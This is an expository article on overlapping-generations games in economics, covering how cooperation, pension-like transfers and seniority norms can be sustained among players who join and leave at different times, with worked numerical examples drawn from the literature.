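# Overlapping-generations games: cooperation among players who come and go

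## Why a known last period undermines cooperation

An overlapping-generations game never ends, but each player stays for only a limited number of periods. Players leave at different times, and newcomers replace them. Economists use such games to study groups that outlive their members. In *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, Kim and Morooka (2023) give the example of an organization with a fixed retirement age. Employees join young and work with colleagues of other ages until they retire, though some were already old when the organization began. The economic model behind these games goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1958. Economists have since applied it to pensions, tax policy, regulators' dealings with firms, and relations between old and young members of a political party (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, 1998).

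In all of these settings, somebody is always about to leave, and that person has little to fear from the people who stay. This problem is clearest in a simpler case, where everyone leaves at once.

### Two players who start and finish together

A stage game is a one-period game that players repeat every period. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma below, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

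| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is dominant, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

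Suppose the same two people play exactly twice, and both see the result of round one before they play round two. We can solve this game by backward induction, which means working out play from the last period to the first, taking later play as known. If both cooperated in round one, each already has 3. Their totals after round two will be 6 each if they cooperate again, 8 and 3 if only one defects, and 4 each if both defect. Adding 3 to every payoff doesn't change how either player ranks the outcomes, so both defect. The same is true after any other result in round one. Both players can foresee this, so in round one they know that round two will bring each of them 1 whatever they do now. Round one is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma with totals of 4, 1, 6 and 2 instead of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and they defect there too.

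Adding rounds does not help when the players know which round is last. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, considers a game of twenty rounds. Both players will defect in round 20, so cooperating in round 19 gains them nothing and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Constant defection is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing after any history of play. This requirement excludes threats that a player would not carry out. Rasmusen shows that constant defection is also the only outcome under the weaker notion of Nash equilibrium, which requires only that strategies be best replies to each other as the game actually unfolds. Any plan that leads a player to cooperate in the final round does worse than the same plan with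 defection in that round.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Repeated Games* give the general result that if the stage game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, players who repeat it a fixed number of times will play that equilibrium every time. With more than one equilibrium, players can sometimes cooperate before the last round. The notes include an example that resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players get 4 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if one does each. But there is also a third action, which gives them 3 each if both choose it and 0 each if only one does. The equilibria of this stage game include a good one in which both take the third action and a bad one in which both defect. Players who meet twice can therefore agree to play the good equilibrium in round two if both cooperated in round one, and the bad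 one otherwise. A player gets 4 + 3 = 7 by keeping to the agreement, compared with 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting in round one.

A last round undermines cooperation when players' behaviour in it cannot depend on what happened earlier. This point is central to Benoît and Krishna's account in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1999). They treat a repeated game as a series of ordinary rounds followed by an end-game, and ask whether the end-game gives players enough to threaten one another with. The end-game of a plain Prisoner's Dilemma gives them no such threats.

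The unravelling argument predicts actual behaviour poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people play long games of known length much as they play games of indefinite length until the final few rounds. The argument assumes that each player is sure the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on, and that they remain sure even after a long run of mutual cooperation, which by the same argument rational players would not produce. If a player even slightly suspects that the other might cooperate for a while, it can be worthwhile to do the same. Still, the exception for the final rounds suggests that backward induction correctly identifies where cooperation is weakest, even if it exaggerates how far the breakdown spreads to earlier rounds.

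### When the same players never stop

If the same two players play forever, there is no last round from which to start backward induction. They can then use a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until someone departs from the agreed play and then withdrawing cooperation. In the harshest version, they withdraw it permanently.

Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period later. In the running example, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). Those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1/2.

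A folk theorem generalizes this. If players are patient enough, every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff is an equilibrium outcome, or close to one. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. Here it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. Rasmusen complains that permanent cooperation is an equilibrium outcome of the endless game, but so is almost anything else, including permanent defection.

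An infinite horizon does not guarantee cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna describe an infinite Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, an exploited cooperator gets −3, and the discount factor falls towards one half over time. If a lone defector gets 5, nobody ever cooperates in equilibrium, however patient the players are at the outset. If a lone defector gets 4, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. The outcome depends on whether players have enough to lose at late dates. With a discount factor of one half, future cooperation is worth 2 in total, which is less than the 3 a player gains by defecting when the payoff is 5, but equal to the gain when the payoff is 4.

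A known last period matters when players come and go, because a player close to retirement has almost nothing to lose by defecting, even though the community continues indefinitely.

### The smallest game with staggered replacement

In the formal version that Kim and Morooka use, the game has a fixed number of positions, n, which are always filled. Each player lives for nT periods, and every T periods one player leaves and a newcomer takes the position. An overlap is the T periods between two departures, during which the same set of players interacts. The smallest case has two positions and overlaps of one period. Each player then lives for two periods, first as the young player and then as the old one, and in each period the young and old players play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

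The old will defect because they are in their last period, when defection is dominant and nobody can reward or punish them afterwards. An agreement that required the old to cooperate would fail immediately, so the players make a more modest one. The young cooperate, the old defect, and if any young player defects, everybody defects from then on.

| Period | Old player | Young player | Payoffs (old, young) |
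|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann defects | Ben cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Ben defects | Carla cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Carla defects | Dan cooperates | 5, 0 |

Ben's first period looks like a bad bargain, since he cooperates with someone who he knows will defect. He does it because Carla will cooperate with him in period 2 only if he has cooperated with Ann in period 1. If he keeps to the agreement, his life yields 0 + 5 = 5. If he defects on Ann he gets 1, Carla then defects on him, and he gets 1 again, so his life yields 1 + 1 = 2. With discounting, the comparison is between 5δ and 1 + δ, and Ben cooperates if

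5δ ≥ 1 + δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/4.

The threat behind this agreement is credible because once a young player has defected, everyone expects everyone else to defect, and the best reply to a defector is to defect. The agreement is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, even though every player has a known last period and defects in it. Ben's last period differs from the last round of the finite game in that Carla is also playing, and it is not her last. She can base her treatment of him on what he did before, so he has something to lose by defecting earlier.

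The threshold of 1/4 is lower than the 1/2 that the permanent pair needed, because a young player has less to gain by defecting. Cooperating gives up only 1 (0 instead of 1, since the old partner defects anyway), while defecting risks a loss of 4 a period later. Turnover itself does not lower the threshold, since a permanent pair who took turns exploiting each other would face the same condition.

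The arrangement produces a total of 5 per period, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. Without discounting, a player averages 2.5 per period of life instead of 3. Players who live only two periods spend half their time in the game in their last period, so some loss is unsurprising. Longer lives leave more room for cooperation. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, built a theory of long-lived organizations on overlapping games, and Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for players whose lives and overlaps are long enough.

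### What the example relies on

Cooperation requires that there always be a new young player. Suppose everyone knows that the game will stop after period 100. The young player of period 100 will not play again in old age, and so defects. The young player of period 99 therefore expects to face defection in old age regardless, and defects too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier young player, back to Ben, even though most of these players never meet. Staggered entry matters as much as the game having no end. If players entered and left in pairs, even an endless succession of pairs would not help, because both members of each pair would reach their last period together.

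Cooperation can survive when the end of a game is uncertain, but this depends on the kind of uncertainty. Rasmusen distinguishes two cases. A game that will stop at some unknown date before a fixed deadline behaves like a finite game, because the longest possible future shrinks as the deadline approaches. A game with a constant chance of stopping in each period has the same expected remaining length at every date, and cooperation can survive in it. Offerman and colleagues used a constant chance in their laboratory test of an overlapping-generations game, where an infinite line of players was impossible. After each choice, another player followed with a probability of 90 per cent. If Ben's old age arrived with that probability, and he got nothing otherwise, his threshold would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.28.

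Newcomers must also know the history. Carla has to punish Ben for something he did before she entered. If she cannot find out what he did, her choice cannot depend on it, and Ben does best by defecting in both periods of his life.

How much Carla needs to know depends on the rule. She would need to know only Ben's own conduct if each young player treated an old partner as that partner had treated the old a period earlier. But this rule, a form of tit-for-tat, is not subgame perfect, as Offerman and colleagues point out for a closely related game. Suppose Ben has defected on Ann. Under the rule, Carla should now defect on Ben, but Dan will see only that she defected and will defect on her in turn, which leaves her with 1 + δ. If she cooperates with Ben instead, Dan will cooperate with her, and she gets 5δ. She prefers to cooperate whenever δ is above 1/4, so the patience that makes Ben willing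 to cooperate also makes her unwilling to punish him.

The harsher agreement avoids this because, after Ben's offence, Dan will defect on Carla whatever she does. A milder remedy is for Dan to recognize that Carla's defection was a justified refusal, in which a player withholds cooperation from someone who has forfeited it, and to cooperate with her. Either way, Dan has to know about both Ben and Carla. In *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, Li and Lukyanov build a similar distinction into what the community observes. In their model, members of two large populations live for two periods and meet at random, and a player's defection becomes public if the partner was cooperating.

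Finally, the players must expect the rule to last. When Ben sacrifices for Ann, he relies on repayment from Carla, who is not yet in the game and has promised him nothing. She will repay him only if she expects Dan to repay her. If everyone expects defection instead, each player does best by defecting. Offerman and colleagues stress that this equilibrium without cooperation always exists alongside the cooperative one, so the payoffs alone do not determine which one a community reaches.

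Ben may cooperate even if he isn't certain that Carla will follow the rule. Let q be the probability he assigns to her following it, and suppose that otherwise she defects whatever he has done. Cooperating is then worth δ(1 + 4q) to him and defecting is worth 1 + δ, so he cooperates only if 4δq is at least 1. This requires q to be at least about 0.28 when δ = 0.9 and at least 0.5 when δ = 0.5. When δ = 0.25, any doubt makes him defect.

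## Transfers from young to old that enforce themselves

The bargain between Ben and Carla works like a pension. Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, described an economy in which people have no physical means of saving for old age, and asked how they could still avoid poverty in retirement. According to The Economist (2017), Maurice Allais had described a similar model in 1947.

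### Why the old have nothing to trade

People in Samuelson's model work for two periods and are retired for a third. Nothing they produce lasts from one period to the next, so retired people can consume only what workers give them at the time. Lee (2019), in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*, explains that Samuelson left out durable goods and capital because he wanted to show that interest does not depend on them.

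A young worker would happily give up some goods now for goods in retirement. But today's retired people can't make that trade, because they will be dead when repayment is due, and the people who will be working then haven't been born. The only possible loans are from older workers to young workers, who will still be working a period later and can repay the lenders when the lenders are retired.

This loan market works badly. Young workers have an income and would rather save than borrow, so they borrow only on extremely good terms. With logarithmic utility, Lee reports an interest rate of −70 per cent per period, so someone who lends 1 gets back 0.30. If each worker produces 1 unit per working period, people then consume about 1.43 in the first period of life, 0.43 in the second and 0.13 in retirement. Dividing the same output equally would give everyone 0.67 in every period.

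Lee traces the failure to accounting. If people consume equal amounts at every age, they produce goods at an average age of 1.5 periods and consume them at an average age of 2. As a group, they would therefore have to hold claims on future goods. A credit market can't provide these claims on balance, because each person's credit is someone else's debt and the total is always zero.

A chain of gifts avoids this limit, since the receiver owes nothing. The Economist describes the chain as the young lending to their parents and collecting repayment from their children.

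The effect is easiest to see in a smaller version of the model, which Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) use throughout *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*. People live for two periods and have 3 units of goods when young and 1 when old. A life is worth ln(consumption when young) + ln(consumption when old), where ln is the natural logarithm. Because the logarithm rises more slowly as consumption grows, an extra unit matters more to someone who has 1 than to someone who has 3. No trade is possible, and a life without transfers is worth ln 3 + ln 1 = 1.10. If each young person gives 1 unit to the old, everyone consumes 2 in both periods and a life is worth ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. The people who are already old when the gifts begin do even better, since they receive a gift without having made one.

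With a constant population, people get back exactly what they gave. They still gain, because they give when they have plenty and receive when they have little. If the population grows at a rate n per period, there are 1 + n young people for each old person, so a gift of 1 earns a return of n. Samuelson called this the biological interest rate. Kay, in *The welfare state's a worthy Ponzi scheme*, remarks that the arrangement is better than any individual solution for every generation except the one alive on judgment day. That exception matters only if people can foresee judgment day, in which case the transfers unravel from the end, as cooperation did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

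Samuelson offered two remedies, money and a social compact. With money, the old hold tokens that have no use of their own, and the young accept them for goods because they expect the next generation to do the same. In Prescott and Ríos-Rull's example, each old person holds one token, and if a token always buys 1 unit of goods, everyone again consumes 2 units when young and 2 when old. But tokens can also lose value over time. If a token buys q units today, people are content to hold exactly one only if it will buy q/(3 − 2q) in the next period. If a token buys 0.5 units at first, its value must therefore fall to 0.25, then 0.1, then about 0.04, and later generations end up almost as poor in old age as they would be without money.

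Samuelson likened the compact to the social contracts of Hobbes and Rousseau. Under it, workers support the old today and can count on support in their own retirement, guaranteed by "a draft on the yet-unborn". The unborn have not agreed to this, and though a government could force them to pay, they will eventually become the voters and officials who decide whether to keep the law. So each new generation needs a reason to honour the compact.

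### Hammond's rule

In *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?*, Hammond (1975) found such a reason by treating the chain as a game between selfish players. Each young person decides how much to give to the current old person, who makes no decisions. Economists such as Offerman and colleagues have since had volunteers play similar games in laboratories.

Under a rule that economists credit to Hammond, a young person gives to an old person unless that old person, when young, refused to give to someone deserving. Old people are therefore deserving if they gave when young, or if they refused someone undeserving. Those who are old at the start also count as deserving.

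Suppose the expected gift is 1 unit and anything less counts as a refusal. Ben is young when Ann is old, and Carla is young when Ben is old. Ben's life can turn out in four ways.

| Ben's choice when young | Carla's choice when Ben is old | Ben's consumption | Value of Ben's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Gives | 2, then 2 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Gives | Refuses | 2, then 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Refuses | Gives | 3, then 2 | ln 6 = 1.79 |
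| Refuses | Refuses | 3, then 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |

If Ann is deserving, Ben gets 1.39 by giving and 1.10 by refusing, so he gives. If she is undeserving, he refuses, because Carla will regard his refusal as justified and support him anyway, which gives him 1.79 instead of the 1.39 he would get by giving. Each person makes only one decision in life, and these two cases cover every history Ben could face, so the rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

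Threats often lack credibility because punishing someone also hurts the punisher. Here, Ben punishes Ann by keeping his own goods, and he gains 0.41 by doing so. But he gains only because Carla distinguishes a justified refusal from an unjustified one. If she refused everyone who had ever refused, the rule would fail as tit-for-tat did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ben would then get 1.10 by punishing an undeserving Ann and 1.39 by supporting her, so he would support her.

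The distinction requires a lot of information. Carla needs to know whether Ben gave and, if he didn't, whether Ann was deserving, which depends on what Ann did and to whom. A gift always makes the giver deserving. If several refusals follow, the first refuser is undeserving, the second is deserving because the refusal was justified, and the labels keep alternating. Carla therefore needs to know whether the number of refusals since the last gift is odd or even. Remembering a fixed number of past periods isn't always enough, but a public label would be if people updated it each period. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, shows that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out any such equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

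### Ending all transfers for ever

Prescott and Ríos-Rull describe a simpler equilibrium of Hammond's game. It works like the harsh agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Young people give 1 until somebody refuses, and then nobody gives again.

This rule deters Ben as well as Hammond's does, because under either rule he gets 1.10 if he refuses. Under Hammond's rule, Carla then refuses Ben and gets 1.79, Dan supports Carla, and he and his successors each get 1.39. Under the permanent rule, Carla, Dan and all their successors get only 1.10 because Ben refused.

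The two rules differ more when people make mistakes. Suppose each young person has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally failing to give. Under the permanent rule, the probability that transfers have stopped for good after 100 generations is about 63 per cent. Under Hammond's rule, an isolated accident prevents two gifts, the one due to the intended receiver and the one that the next young person withholds from the offender.

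The threat of ending transfers permanently can also support arrangements that benefit almost no one. Any constant gift of up to 2 units is an equilibrium. With a gift of 2, people consume 1 when young and 3 when old, which gives them a lifetime utility of 1.10, the same as without transfers. Only the original old gain, since they consume 3 in both periods and get 2.20. Every later generation gives only because it would otherwise receive nothing when old.

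### Declaring a fresh start

Both rules assume that the community remembers an offence and acts on it. But after a refusal under the permanent rule, Carla and everyone after her would be better off forgetting it and starting again. Ben could take advantage of this by refusing Ann, announcing that her scheme has ended, and inviting Carla to join a new one in which he is the first old person. If Carla accepts, he consumes 3 and then 2, and his life is worth 1.79.

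Prescott and Ríos-Rull make this the centre of their criticism of the standard theory. They imagine that young people can move to another island, where the next generation will be born, and leave the old behind. In the version with money, an old person offers a token to a young one, who replies that she might as well issue tokens herself. This is tempting even if nobody has misbehaved, because the founders of the scheme got 1.79 and their successors get 1.39, although everyone starts life with the same 3 units and the same opportunities. Prescott and Ríos-Rull argue that if the founders could persuade the next generation to support them, any later generation should be able to do the same. They therefore require every generation to do at least as well as the founders, a "no-restarting condition" that a constant gift of 1 does not meet.

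The same problem arises in cooperative game theory. The core of a game is the set of allocations that no group could improve on by acting alone. In this economy the core is empty, because the later generations can always do better among themselves by giving nothing to the earlier ones.

Hammond's rule withstands the objection better than the permanent rule does. Suppose Ben announces his fresh start and Carla expects Dan to keep applying the old rule. Under the permanent rule she would get 1.10, less than the 1.39 she would get in Ben's scheme, so she would want everybody, including Dan, to accept the new scheme. Under Hammond's rule she can justifiably refuse Ben and get 1.79, so she has a good reason to insist that the old scheme never ended.

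But her insistence works only if Dan agrees. If Dan will treat Ben as a founder, then Ben counts as deserving, and Carla gets 1.10 by refusing him. A fresh start succeeds if people expect it to. Prescott and Ríos-Rull think rational people must expect this, because Ben is in the same position as the founders were. His endowment and opportunities are the same as theirs, but his history is different, because no one had a claim on the founders under an existing scheme. Subgame perfection allows Carla and Dan to care about that difference, but the no-restarting condition does not, so how convincing the condition is depends on whether a real community would see a second beginning as no different from the first.

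### Gifts that start small

Prescott and Ríos-Rull then ask what a community can achieve under their condition. They define an organizational equilibrium as the feasible plan that is best for the founders among those that leave every later generation at least as well off as the founders. They mean the concept to cover any arrangement that outlives its founders, such as firms, guilds, governments, criminal gangs and economics departments.

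In the running pension example, the most that every generation can have is ln 4. The founders give nothing, so they reach this level if the gift a₁ that they receive satisfies 3(1 + a₁) = 4, which makes it 1/3. For each later generation the condition is

(3 − aₜ)(1 + aₜ₊₁) = 4,

where aₜ is what generation t gives and aₜ₊₁ is what it receives. The solution is aₜ = t/(t + 2).

| Generation | Gives when young | Receives when old | Consumption |
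|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 0 | 1/3 | 3, then 1.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.67, then 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2.5, then 1.6 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 2.4, then 1.67 |

The gifts rise towards 1, and every player's lifetime utility is 1.39. If somebody in generation 3 refuses to give and begins again as a founder, the next young person gives 1/3, and the refuser's lifetime utility is again ln 3 + ln(4/3) = 1.39. Refusing therefore gains the player nothing, so the community doesn't need to do more than treat every refuser as a founder.

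This protection leaves the founders worse off than if gifts were 1 from the outset, which would give them 1.79. No one else gains from their loss, so the plan is inefficient. It also leaves people indifferent between continuing and starting over, so a small extra benefit of starting over, such as a founder's freedom to choose the rules, would be enough to make them do it.

A person in generation 3 might also try to move the scheme back only part of the way by claiming to be in generation 1. This would be easy if people could see only the most recent gift. Prescott and Ríos-Rull prove that the plan withstands such claims too, and that it is the only solution to the founders' problem that does.

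### A contract that the old can sell

The young are tempted to start over because they can freely copy the old scheme. Prescott and Ríos-Rull show how much this matters by giving the founders a tree that later generations cannot reproduce. Each young generation buys the tree from the old and later sells it to the next. Even if the tree bears no fruit, trading it at a price of 1 gives everyone after the founders 2 units in each period, as a constant gift of 1 would. Yet this outcome satisfies the no-restarting condition, because a young person who doesn't buy the tree has none to sell in old age.

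Kotlikoff, Persson and Svensson (1986), in *Laws as Assets*, had already proposed that a law or social contract could serve as such an asset. They wanted to solve the time-consistency problem, in which a government would like to promise a policy that it will later want to abandon. The standard example is a tax on capital. The government does best to promise low taxes at first so that people will save and invest. Once they have invested, a heavy tax raises money without undoing the investment, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Investors can foresee this, so they save less.

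In their solution, each old generation owns a law that sets the better policy and sells it to the young, who pay through taxes. The old obey the law because they cannot sell it if they have broken it. The young buy it because it is worth more to them than it costs, and because setting up their own law would be worse. The published version, *Social Contracts as Assets* (1988), uses this arrangement to show how a community can avoid excessive taxes on capital even though every government is tempted to impose them.

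The law gives more protection when it is harder to replace. Suppose the existing law is worth 5 to the young and a new one would be worth 4 after the costs of establishing it. The young will then pay at most 1 for the existing law, and the old will break it whenever they can gain more than 1. If a new law were free and just as good, the price would fall to zero and the old would lose nothing by breaking the existing one. So the solution works when Prescott and Ríos-Rull's assumption of costless restarting does not hold.

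This is plausible because institutions are often expensive to set up. Engineer, Esteban and Sakovics (1997) studied transfers that depend on institutions that are costly to change, and found that under certain conditions the first old generation benefits from building them. Prescott and Ríos-Rull object that this work does not model the institutions explicitly. Without such a model, it's hard to explain why a new institution would cost a later generation more than it cost the founders, unless the later generation has to overcome people's attachment to the old one.

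### Linking pensions to investment in the young

Children, like the old, need support, and a generation that builds schools or protects the environment does so largely for people who come after it. Shubik (1980), in *Intergenerational Political Economy*, studied a game with three-period lives in which the middle-aged divide the available goods among the young, themselves and the old. Selfish middle-aged people have a reason to establish support for the old, because they will soon be old. They will never be children again, so they have no similar reason to spend anything on the young.

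Antonio Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, showed that pensions can give a selfish generation a reason to invest in later ones. He calls education and environmental protection forward goods, because they benefit later generations, and pensions backward goods, because they benefit earlier ones. Forward goods alone give a selfish generation nothing in return, but working people can make their support for the old conditional on what the old did for the young. Someone who neglected the schools then loses a pension, just as someone who neglected the old does under Hammond's rule.

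The pension example can be extended to show how much investment this makes possible. Add a childhood before the two adult periods, and suppose that each working adult gives 1 unit to the old and spends k units on children. The children benefit while they are young, and their adult endowments remain 3 and 1. An adult who does both consumes 2 − k and then 2. One who does neither consumes 3 and then 1. Doing both is worthwhile if

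2(2 − k) ≥ 3, that is, if k ≤ 1/2.

A pension of 1 can therefore support up to half a unit of investment. A pension of about 0.73 can support slightly more, about 0.54, because it leaves workers with more to spend. Selfish adults invest nothing if there is no pension.

The pension has this effect only if people can withhold it. Rangel found that compulsory pensions crowd out voluntary investment in forward goods, since retired people then receive their money regardless of what they did for the young. Investment may also fall if people stop expecting pensions to last, because an adult who expects no support in old age loses nothing by neglecting the next generation.

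Neither the pension nor its link to investment in children is inevitable. Another equilibrium has the same pension and no investment, and gives every adult 1.39, compared with 1.10 when k is 1/2. Each working generation would therefore like to stop spending on children and keep the pension. It can if the next generation goes on paying regardless, which brings back the problem of fresh starts. Economists have looked for evidence, both in families and in public pension programmes, on whether support in old age depends on how people treated their children or their own parents.

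## Organizations whose members retire at different times

Members of a firm, a political party or a village militia put effort into something they all share, whereas a pension passes goods from one person to another. Each member can therefore enjoy the others' work without doing any. Cremer argued that such organizations get more cooperation than a one-period analysis would predict, because they continue after each member leaves.

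### A team that replaces one member each period

In one example, a team has four members, who each stay for four periods. At the end of every period the oldest member leaves and a newcomer replaces them. A member who works gives up 5 and provides 2 to everyone in the team, including themselves. One member's effort is therefore worth 8 to the team, but the worker recovers only 2 of the 5, so shirking is dominant.

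If everyone always worked, each member would get 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 per period and 12 over a career. If the four joined and left together, backward induction from their last period would imply that nobody ever works, and each member would get 0 over a career.

Staggered retirement makes an agreement possible. The three younger members work, the oldest shirks, and if anyone shirks too early, nobody works again. The bargain between Ben and Carla in the Prisoner's Dilemma was the smallest case of this. In the larger team, call the members Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan, from oldest to youngest. Three of them work, so everyone receives 6. Ann keeps all of it, while the others have 1 left after the cost of their effort. A full career is worth

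4 × 6 − 3 × 5 = 9.

A member who shirks too early saves 5 but loses the 2 that their own effort would have brought them. They gain 3 immediately but lose out later, when nobody works.

| Member | Gain from shirking now | Later payoffs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ben (third period) | 3 | 6 |
| Carla (second period) | 3 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Dan (first period) | 3 | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 |

All three therefore work. The threat is credible for the same reason as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ben keeps working because he will take over Ann's position in the next period. Her 6 is a terminal bonus, a high payoff that members receive at the end of their stay if the team has kept to the agreement.

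These figures leave out discounting, which changes who is most tempted. With a discount factor δ, Ben works if 6δ is at least 3, so δ must be at least 1/2. Dan works if δ + δ² + 6δ³ is at least 3, so δ must be at least about 0.68. When δ is below 5/6, Dan has less to lose than Ben because most of his reward is three periods away.

Under the agreement, each member shirks for a quarter of their career, which loses 3 of the 12 that constant work would bring. In a team of ten who each stay for ten periods, the loss would be only a tenth. Kandori's folk theorem extends this point to any stage game.

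### When working is a net loss

In the example, even the members who work gain in every period. *Working and Shirking* (Dickson and Shepsle 2001) also considers groups in which they don't. In its model, N members join in each period and stay for S periods. One member's effort gives 1 to everybody in the group and takes c from the member who works, where c is more than 1 but less than NS. Nobody would work for their own share alone, but everybody would be better off if all worked.

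Under a seniority norm, members work for their first k periods and shirk from then on. Each member receives Nk per period. Dickson and Shepsle credit Cremer with proving that if Nk is at least c, so that workers do not lose by working, every seniority norm with k below S is an equilibrium. The last working period is the critical one in this case, as it was for Ben.

If Nk is less than c, workers lose in every working period, and newcomers are the most tempted because they have all of those losses ahead of them. A newcomer gets NSk − ck by keeping to the norm. By shirking at once, the newcomer gets Nk − 1 in that period and nothing afterwards. The norm therefore survives if

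k(c − N(S − 1)) ≤ 1.

Suppose the cost of working in the team of four rises from 5 to 7. In Dickson and Shepsle's units, c is then 3.5, and the condition allows at most two periods of work. If the team still required three, Dan would lose 1 in each of his first three periods and then receive 6, for a total of 3, but he could get 4 by shirking immediately. If the team requires two, he gets 2 whether he works or shirks, which is just enough to keep him working.

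### Why the hardest tasks can go to the youngest

Cremer applied his theory to careers and showed that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks. The team of four illustrates one reason. Suppose the three tasks cost 9, 4 and 2 instead of 5 each, and each still gives everyone 2. The total cost is still 15, so a completed career is worth 9 regardless of the order in which members do the tasks.

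If members take the hardest task first, they get −3, 2, 4 and then 6, and without discounting nobody gains by shirking. In the opposite order, Ben has the hardest task, which lowers his payoff by 9. If he does it, he gets −3 now and 6 in the next period, a total of 3. He can get 4 by shirking now, so he shirks and the agreement fails.

Moving the hard task to the start of the career removes Ben's temptation and leaves the newcomer's total unchanged. Ann could take on only a task whose burden to her was less than 2, which she would do for her own share of the benefit.

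Impatience weakens the case for this order. A newcomer whose tasks take 9, 4 and 2 units of effort needs a discount factor of about 0.79, compared with 0.68 when every task takes 5. Dickson and Shepsle also point out that a young warrior becomes more skilled before his strength declines, and that legislators may keep improving for most of their careers. A team that gives its hardest work to beginners may therefore need more effort to do the same work.

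### Seniority, dependency and sabbaticals

Members don't have to do all their work at the start. Dickson and Shepsle look for equilibria in which members of the same age behave alike, and sort them into three kinds. Besides seniority norms, there are dependency norms, under which members shirk before they begin work, and sabbatical norms, under which they take breaks between periods of work. All three end with a stretch of shirking, because nobody will work in their last period. The team of four, with a cost of 5, can sustain at least one norm of each kind.

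| Norm | Periods of work | Payoffs in periods 1 to 4 | Value of a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long seniority | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 6 | 9 |
| Short seniority | 1, 2 | −1, −1, 4, 4 | 6 |
| Dependency | 2, 3 | 4, −1, −1, 4 | 6 |
| Sabbatical | 1, 3 | −1, 4, −1, 4 | 6 |
| Nobody works | None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The dependency norm is only just sustainable, because a member about to begin work expects payoffs of −1, −1 and 4. These total 2, the same as the immediate payoff from shirking.

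Each additional period of work that a norm requires adds 8 − 5 = 3 to the value of a career, because a member loses 5 by working one more period but gains 8 from having one more worker in all four periods. Dickson and Shepsle prove that for any dependency equilibrium there is a seniority equilibrium that newcomers would prefer. The group can reach it by keeping the same retirement date and having members start work as soon as they join.

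This proof assumes that effort is equally burdensome at every age and that members do not discount future benefits. Dropping those assumptions makes it easier to see why groups might excuse their youngest members. In Dickson and Shepsle's example of tribal defence, boys may be too weak to fight but able to mind animals. A new legislator may need time to secure a district before doing much for the party. Heavy discounting also favours dependency and sabbaticals, since both let members receive some of the benefits earlier.

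Sabbaticals make it harder to tell who is breaking the rules, because colleagues need good records to know whether someone who is idle this year is entitled to be. The move from warrior to elder is easier to follow, since a ceremony can mark it. Dickson and Shepsle also suggest that university sabbaticals began because effort is burdensome, and they trace the practice to trustees' worries about burnout.

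### Which norm would members vote for?

Among the seniority norms that are equilibria, newcomers prefer the one with the most work. So do members in their last period, who have finished working and want as many others as possible to work. Members in between may disagree. In the team of four, Ben gets 1 + 6 = 7 under the long norm and 4 + 4 = 8 under the short one, which would let him stop working immediately. The other three do better under the long norm, so it wins a vote by three to one.

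Majorities can also choose less work than newcomers would like. Dickson and Shepsle give an example in which five members join in each period and stay for eleven periods, so the group always has 55 members. Each unit of effort gives every member a payoff of 1, and the group can sustain any seniority norm of up to ten periods of work. They compare three costs of effort.

| Cost of effort | Norm that wins a majority |
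|---|---|
| 23 | 10 periods of work |
| 33 | 10 periods of work |
| 43 | 8 periods of work |

Extending the norm by one period gives each member 5 more units of benefit in every period they have left, because five more people will be working. Members who have yet to do the extra work would also bear its cost of 43, so they want the extension only if they have at least nine periods left. Everyone in periods 4 to 10 therefore prefers the norm under which their own work has just ended. The median preference is for a norm of eight periods. Under that norm, a whole career is worth 8 × (55 − 43) = 96, compared with 120 under the ten-period norm.

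Dickson and Shepsle prove that one norm beats or ties every alternative in a majority vote. Each member likes a norm less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction, so the median favourite wins. The group has the same mix of ages in every period, so later votes give the same result.

The result depends on every member having an equal vote, but Dickson and Shepsle acknowledge that tribal elders and senior members of Congress often have more influence. The vote would favour longer work if people in their final period had more influence, and shorter work if those nearing the end of their duties did.

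### When nobody can see who shirked

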